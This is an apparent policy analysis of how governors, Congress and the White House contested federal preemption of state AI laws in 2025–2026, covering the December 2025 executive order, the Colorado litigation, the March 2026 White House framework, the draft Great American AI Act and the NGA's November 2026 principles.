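The National Governors Association wrote to Congress about the NDAA, but its letter did not mention AI. In the letter, dated December 10, Moore and Stitt (2025), the association's vice chair and chair, told the leaders of the armed services committees that the new text failed to protect governors' authority over the National Guard. A provision in the previous year's NDAA had allowed the transfer of Guard units to the US Space Force without governors' consent, and Moore and Stitt asked Congress to restore the consent requirement or repeal the provision. Negotiators had released a text without AI preemption three days earlier, so AI was no longer at issue in the bill.

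No letter or statement from the NGA to Congress on AI preemption has surfaced from August to December 2025, although one may exist.

On December 19 five other associations criticized the executive order in NASCIO's *Joint Statement on the Presidential Executive Order*. The signers were NASCIO, the US Conference of Mayors, the National League of Cities, the Council of State Governments and the National Conference of State Legislatures. They warned of uncertainty about federal funding and of costly lawsuits, and proposed an AI working group with members from all levels of government. The NGA did not sign, nor did the associations of counties and of city managers, both of which had signed the joint letter against the moratorium in June.

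### How the executive order works

Trump announced on December 8 that he would sign a "ONE RULE" order that week and complained that companies could not be expected to get fifty approvals for everything they did. The draft had been public since November, and Reuters' sources had said the effort was on hold while Congress debated the NDAA.

The order, published as the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives instructions to several parts of the executive branch:

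| Who acts | What the order requires | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney General | Create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws | January 10, 2026 |
| Commerce Department | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws, and refer some to the task force | March 11, 2026 |
| Commerce Department | Deny some broadband money to states with laws on the list, as far as federal law allows | March 11, 2026 |
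| All agencies | Assess whether they may put similar conditions on their discretionary grants | None |
| Federal Trade Commission | Explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices preempts state laws that make AI alter truthful output | March 11, 2026 |
| Federal Communications Commission | Begin deciding whether to adopt a disclosure standard that overrides conflicting state laws | 90 days after the Commerce list |
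| White House advisers | Draft legislation that would preempt state AI laws | None |

Much of the executive order's effect depends on which state laws the Commerce Department lists. Utah's chatbot disclosure law could be among them, because the department must identify laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. If it were listed, Utah would become ineligible for some broadband money, and other agencies could refuse the state grants unless it signed a binding agreement not to enforce the law while it received them. The Justice Department could also sue. Utah could keep fining companies until it agreed to stop or a court ruled against the law.

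The broadband money at stake is the BEAD program funding that states do not need for building networks. The Trump administration had cut the cost of construction projects, which left states and territories with about $21 billion, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025). That is more than forty times the $500 million in new money Cruz had offered in June.

Bullock (2025) writes in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* that the funding conditions are the part of the order most likely to change what states do. He cites an argument by Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry that small conservative states with large rural populations need the money, while California and New York can afford to lose it. If they are right, the conditions would put the most pressure on states like Arkansas, whose governor had already objected, and the least on California and New York,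 whose AI rules the industry was fighting hardest.

The proposed legislation must not preempt state laws on child safety, most aspects of data centers, or the state's own use of AI. Bullock points out that these exemptions do not bind the task force or the agencies that award grants. The task force could therefore sue over a state's child safety law, although he thinks the new wording makes that less likely. Trump's advisers also removed the draft's criticism of California's transparency law for large AI companies, so Colorado's anti-discrimination law is the only state law the order singles out.

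### Why the order cannot void a state law

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch, not a statute, so the Supremacy Clause generally does not place it above state law. Bullock therefore concludes that this one "does not, and could not, preempt any state AI laws". During the NDAA negotiations, Rounds had already said he was not sure the White House could do more than urge Congress to act.

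A federal agency can preempt state law through regulation only if Congress has given it the authority to do so. The Federal Communications Commission would need such authority for its disclosure standard. The Federal Trade Commission's statement would only give the agency's reading of an existing law, and a judge could disagree with that reading.

The task force faces a similar limit, because it has to persuade a court that a state law is already invalid. The order suggests two grounds. One is that the state law conflicts with existing federal regulations, but few of those cover AI. The other is that the state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce. Courts judge that claim under the dormant commerce clause, a doctrine that limits how far states may burden interstate trade even when Congress has passed no law on the subject.

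This second ground is the patchwork argument made as a constitutional claim, and Bullock doubts it would work against the best-known AI laws. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the farmers it affected were in other states. Such laws are generally safe unless they deliberately favor in-state businesses. Supporters of preemption rely instead on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which lets courts strike down a neutral law if its burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. To win under *Pike*, the Justice Department would have to convince a judge that a legislature had badly misjudged the benefits of its own AI law.

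Justice Neil Gorsuch, borrowing a phrase from Brandeis's laboratories dissent, wrote in *Ross* that voters may "try novel social and economic experiments" if they wish. A California rule's effect on products sold in Ohio may therefore do little to defeat the rule in court, though it is a serious objection to the laboratories argument as policy. But Bullock expects that the task force could win against a law that burdened out-of-state developers and exempted local ones.

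### Lawsuits and funding since the order

Attorney General Pam Bondi created the task force on January 9, 2026, with the Justice Department memo *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). The department first intervened against a state AI law on April 24, when it moved to join a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department objected that the state's law against AI discrimination exempted algorithms designed to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination. That objection is about unequal treatment and has little to do with the burden of following different rules in fifty states.

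The task force may not have been behind the move. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* noted that the department's announcement did not mention the task force.

A judge soon paused the case at the joint request of xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, because state legislators might change the law before it took effect, Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* reported. Colorado did repeal the law before then, and its replacement is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026).

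The one state law that Trump's order criticized by name is therefore gone, but the order does not fully explain why. Colorado legislators had tried to delay the law in May 2025, before the order, and Governor Jared Polis had doubted it since signing it. The lawsuit probably added to the pressure, but it is little evidence of whether the department's arguments would succeed against a state that defended its law to the end.

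In November 2026 the Justice Department announced another AI task force, this one to coordinate its criminal and civil enforcement against misuse of the technology (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). It is unclear how the new group's work will affect the older one, or whether any state has lost broadband money or other grants over its AI laws. The order's request for legislation led to the framework that the White House published in March 2026.

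## From opposing a ban to proposing a division of powers, 2026

In 2025, governors fought bans on state AI regulation that included few or no federal rules. The White House published its recommendations to Congress on March 20, 2026, and governors now faced two proposals that went further in setting out who should regulate what. In November, the National Governors Association (NGA) published its own proposed division of powers.

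### The White House framework

The framework has no legal force. It asks Congress to act in seven areas, including child protection, copyright and job training, and the last is preemption. National Law Review's *The Politics of AI Regulation* (2026) lists three things that states could no longer do: regulate the development of AI, which the White House considers "an inherently interstate phenomenon"; unduly burden people who use AI for something that would be lawful without it; and penalize a developer because someone else broke the law with its model. For example, if a student used an image generator to make a fake nude picture of a classmate, the state could prosecute the student but could not punish the company for the student's crime.

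States would keep their general laws that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud, their zoning power over data centers, and control over how their own agencies buy and use AI. The House moratorium had left the status of general consumer laws to the courts, and the framework would settle it in the states' favor. But the National Law Review mentions no end date, so states would apparently lose their power over AI development permanently.

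In exchange, the states would get some federal regulation. The National Governors Association's *The White House National Legislative Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, a summary from the following week, describes proposals on parental controls, age checks and safeguards against sexual exploitation and self-harm, but much less regulation of companies that build advanced models. The White House preferred existing regulators and industry-led standards to a new federal rulemaking body, and wanted national security agencies to have the expertise to evaluate advanced systems. The states' main complaint of 2025, that Congress would remove their rules without replacing them, therefore still applied to safety at AI companies.

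The NGA made neither that complaint nor any other in its summary. It came closest to a judgment when it said that the White House showed "a preference for a larger federal role" while preserving some state authority. The National Law Review wrote that the NGA had reacted with concern about centralized regulation, but it quoted no statement, and the summary contains no such concern.

House Speaker Mike Johnson, Majority Leader Steve Scalise and three committee chairmen promised on the day of the release to work with both parties on a national law. Two days earlier, Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had defeated the 2025 moratorium, had introduced a preemption bill. It would displace state laws on how frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models, manage catastrophic risks. It would also displace most state laws on digital replicas of people, probably including parts of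 the Tennessee act she had tried to protect in 2025. Unlike the moratorium, the bill would set national rules, which states would help enforce.

### The draft Great American AI Act

On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. They wanted comments from companies, researchers and the public before introducing a bill, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reported that the draft would preempt state laws on AI development for three years. States could still regulate how people use the technology.

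The draft would also impose federal duties on some of the companies that states could no longer regulate. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would undergo audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Neither the 2025 moratorium nor the White House framework included comparable duties.

The draft still pleased few people besides its two sponsors. House Democrats rejected it within hours, Tech Times reported, although Trahan is a Democrat. A safety group told Roll Call that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). WLF (2026), a free-market legal foundation, judged that preemption would need a compromise between the parties.

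About 200 state legislators from 42 states and both parties objected to the draft in a June 16 letter to Congress, published by the AI policy advocacy group ARI (2026). They repeated the argument that states are laboratories, and predicted that technology companies would use the preemption clause in court against state laws that Congress had not meant to cover. They also wrote that the draft would override state laws on AI development "without implementing a federal framework to replace current state protections".

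That last claim is overstated for frontier developers, since the draft would require audits of the largest ones. It is more convincing for the letter's own examples, which include laws on discrimination, privacy and training on copyrighted work. If a small company sold hiring software that rejected older applicants because of its training data, a state could still forbid employers from using it. But the draft would probably preempt a state rule requiring the company to test for bias during development, and its audits would not cover the company because they apply only to four frontier developers.

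No NGA response to the June draft has surfaced, nor has any joint letter from governors. The association's work on AI that year was mostly about jobs. In January it set up a working group of governors' advisers on the future of work. At its summer meeting, which ended on August 1, it announced a $1 million partnership with RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps states retrain workers. The National Governors Association (2026) mentioned neither the draft nor AI preemption in its account of the meeting, although Governors Josh Stein of North Carolina and Phil Scott of Vermont discussed at the meeting the balance of power between states and Washington.

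### Why Moore and Braun formed a council

Maryland's Wes Moore, who became the NGA's chair at that meeting, announced in early October that he was forming a bipartisan group of governors on AI. The vice chair, Mike Braun of Indiana, would help him develop a framework. Moore cited federal inaction, telling the Associated Press that without leadership from the White House and Congress, "the governors cannot just sit on our hands" (*Wes Moore Forms Bipartisan Governors Group on AI, Citing Federal Inaction*, 2026).

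Congress had just left for the midterm campaign. In late September, the only AI measure it could plausibly have passed before the election was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). President Trump had met AI executives at the White House and signed a voluntary accord with them, which included internal and external reviews and which he called "morally binding". Moore called the meeting a "billionaire boys club" and asked who in the room had argued for more transparency or regulation.

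In the month before Moore's announcement, the governors of Maryland, California, Illinois, Oregon and Virginia had separately issued executive orders or taken other steps to set standards for AI. Separate state standards would add to the patchwork that companies complained about, and a common framework could reduce the differences without an act of Congress. Moore also had political reasons to take up the subject. He was running for reelection, and the Associated Press expected AI to matter early in the next presidential campaign, though Moore has said he is not a candidate for president.

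Stein, a Democrat, and Utah's Spencer Cox joined Moore and Braun as the council's leaders. Cox, unlike Braun, had signed the Republican governors' letter against the 2025 moratorium. The four governors named the group the Governors Council to Secure American AI Dominance. "AI dominance" is the Trump administration's phrase, which the Republican governors had also used in their letter.

### The principles of November 2026

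The NGA published the council's principles on November 22. Stanciuc counts six, and the division of powers is the most important for preemption. Under that principle, the federal government would handle national and international risks that arise as companies develop AI. States would keep the flexibility to protect their residents and to govern how people and organizations use AI in areas the states are responsible for.

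Moore had justified the council by citing the federal government's failure to act, yet the council's principles make the federal government responsible for the largest dangers. These positions are compatible, because a governor can want Congress to regulate frontier models and still refuse to wait for it to regulate chatbots for children. The Associated Press also pointed out that states have limited power over a technology that crosses borders.

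Two of the more specific proposals concern frontier models. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg reported that the governors want independent safety reviews of advanced models and want to require developers to report serious security breaches and safety incidents. These proposals resemble the audits in the June draft and go well beyond the White House's March recommendations. It is unclear who would choose the reviewers, which government would receive the incident reports, and whether a company could release a model that failed its review.

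The remaining principles are broader. Policy should advance innovation and protect the public, and governments should help workers whose jobs AI disrupts. Federal and state rules should not duplicate or contradict each other, and they should not favor large companies or keep small ones out of the market. The governors accepted much of the argument against a patchwork of state laws by including these last two provisions.

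Safeguards should also match "credible, evidence-based risks", in Stanciuc's summary, and governments should review them regularly as the technology changes. People who disagree about AI could all accept that wording. An advocate of safety rules might cite test results from current models as evidence of a future catastrophe, while a company might answer that none has happened.

According to *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI* (Charles, 2026), the governors warned that they would judge any attempt to preempt state law against the NGA's standing Principles of Federalism. On Bloomberg's weekend program, the council's four leaders urged Congress to be careful about overriding state AI laws and to work with states on national standards that avoid conflicting rules. The governors did not reject preemption outright, and they asked for less than the seventeen Republican governors and the six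 associations of state and local officials had in 2025. The NGA itself, however, had apparently sent Congress no position that year.

It is hard to establish how many governors support the principles. Moore said in the National Governors Association announcement that governors "from across the country agree" that AI brings both opportunities and risks, but agreement on such a general point does not show that they support the principles. It is also unclear whether members approved the document by the two-thirds vote that the association's 2013 guide requires for a formal policy. More than twenty new governors are expected to take office in early 2027, and they may not feel bound by the principles.

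### The objection that governors do not understand AI

Charles, a columnist for the conservative site Townhall, attacked the governors for demanding a role in regulating something they admitted they did not understand. The column quotes a social media post by Ahmad Shah Mohibi, who wrote that the four leaders had acknowledged that government does not understand AI well enough to regulate it.

No direct reply from the governors has surfaced, but the objection is weaker than the headline suggests. It also applies to Congress, so it gives no reason to move power from the states to Washington. For rules on how AI is used, it may even favor the states, because the argument for states as policy laboratories rests on the same ignorance. The objection is stronger against government safety reviews of frontier models, which require expertise that few public agencies have. The governors' proposal for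 independent reviewers partly answers it, but someone in government would still have to understand the results.

Mohibi wrote that the principles may give states a common starting point, but that effective regulation will depend on turning broad ideas into rules that keep pace with the technology.

### A safety-plan law under the three proposals

All three proposals distinguish between developing AI and using it, but they attach different consequences to the distinction:

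| Proposal | Developing AI | Using AI | State law requiring safety plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House framework, March | States may not regulate it | States keep general laws but may not unduly burden lawful uses | Preempted |
| Great American AI Act draft, June | States may not regulate it for three years | States may regulate it | Preempted for three years |
| NGA principles, November | Federal government handles national and international risks | States may regulate it | Unclear |

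California's 2025 law on the largest AI companies is a good test of the proposed division of powers. Among other duties, it requires them to publish plans for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. The plans mostly cover what a company does while building and testing a model, before any customer uses it.

If Congress adopted the White House framework, it would almost certainly preempt this California law. The state could argue that the plans protect consumers, but the framework preserves consumer protection laws only if they apply generally, and this one applies only to AI. Companies could then stop publishing their plans unless Congress required them to continue, which the White House had not recommended.

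The June draft would probably suspend California's law too, but auditors would examine the largest companies in the meantime. What the auditors had to publish would determine whether the public learned as much from the audits as from the plans. On July 23, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill, with Trahan as a cosponsor. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as drawn from the broader draft. The bill would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). These rules would make much of California's approach national, so the state would have less to lose from preemption.

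California might try to save its law by rewriting it to forbid companies from offering a model to Californians without a published plan, rather than telling them what to publish when they develop one. A judge would then have to decide whether the new rule regulates use, as the state would argue, or development, as the companies would argue because they would have to do the same work under either version.

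The NGA's principles support at least two answers to whether California should keep its law on frontier models. On one reading, catastrophic risk from these models is a national risk that arises in development, so only the federal government should regulate it, and California should give up its law. On another, the principles give the federal government a responsibility without taking any power from the states, so California may protect its residents until Congress does. The governors' warning about overriding state laws and Moore's complaint about federal inaction both favor the second reading.

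Even on the second reading, it is unclear what should happen once Congress acts. If a federal law required the same plan, California's version would duplicate it, which the governors want to avoid. If California required more, companies could comply with both laws by meeting the stricter one, so the two would not necessarily conflict. The principles as Stanciuc and Charles describe them do not specify whether states may exceed federal requirements. This matters most to states like California and New York, which already have AI transparency laws but whose governors are not among the council's four leaders.

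Utah requires a chatbot to identify itself when a customer asks. Because this rule governs how AI is used, it would survive under both the June draft and the NGA's principles. Under the White House framework, its survival would depend on whether a court found the disclosure an undue burden. On consumer rules, then, the governors are closer to Obernolte and Trahan than to the White House.

### Preemption in Congress at the end of 2026

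On the day the NGA published its principles, Obernolte said that Congress could still pass a bipartisan AI law before the end of the year. According to Charles, major parts of the package had cleared committee and were waiting for a vote of the full House. In mid-September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor. A bill that passed the House would still need 60 votes in the Senate.

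The annual defense bill is the other obvious vehicle. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version for fiscal year 2027 and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had tried to use the bill for a different AI measure, an exemption from antitrust law.

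As of early December, no attempt to add preemption of state AI laws to this year's defense bill has become public. That gives the states little reassurance, because House leaders pursued preemption in last year's bill without ever releasing their text.

Any bill that fails to pass before the new Congress meets in January will expire, and its sponsors will have to start again with Democrats in control of both chambers. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the midterms but thinks the election results could lead to a federal standard. The NGA addressed its principles to "the incoming Congress".
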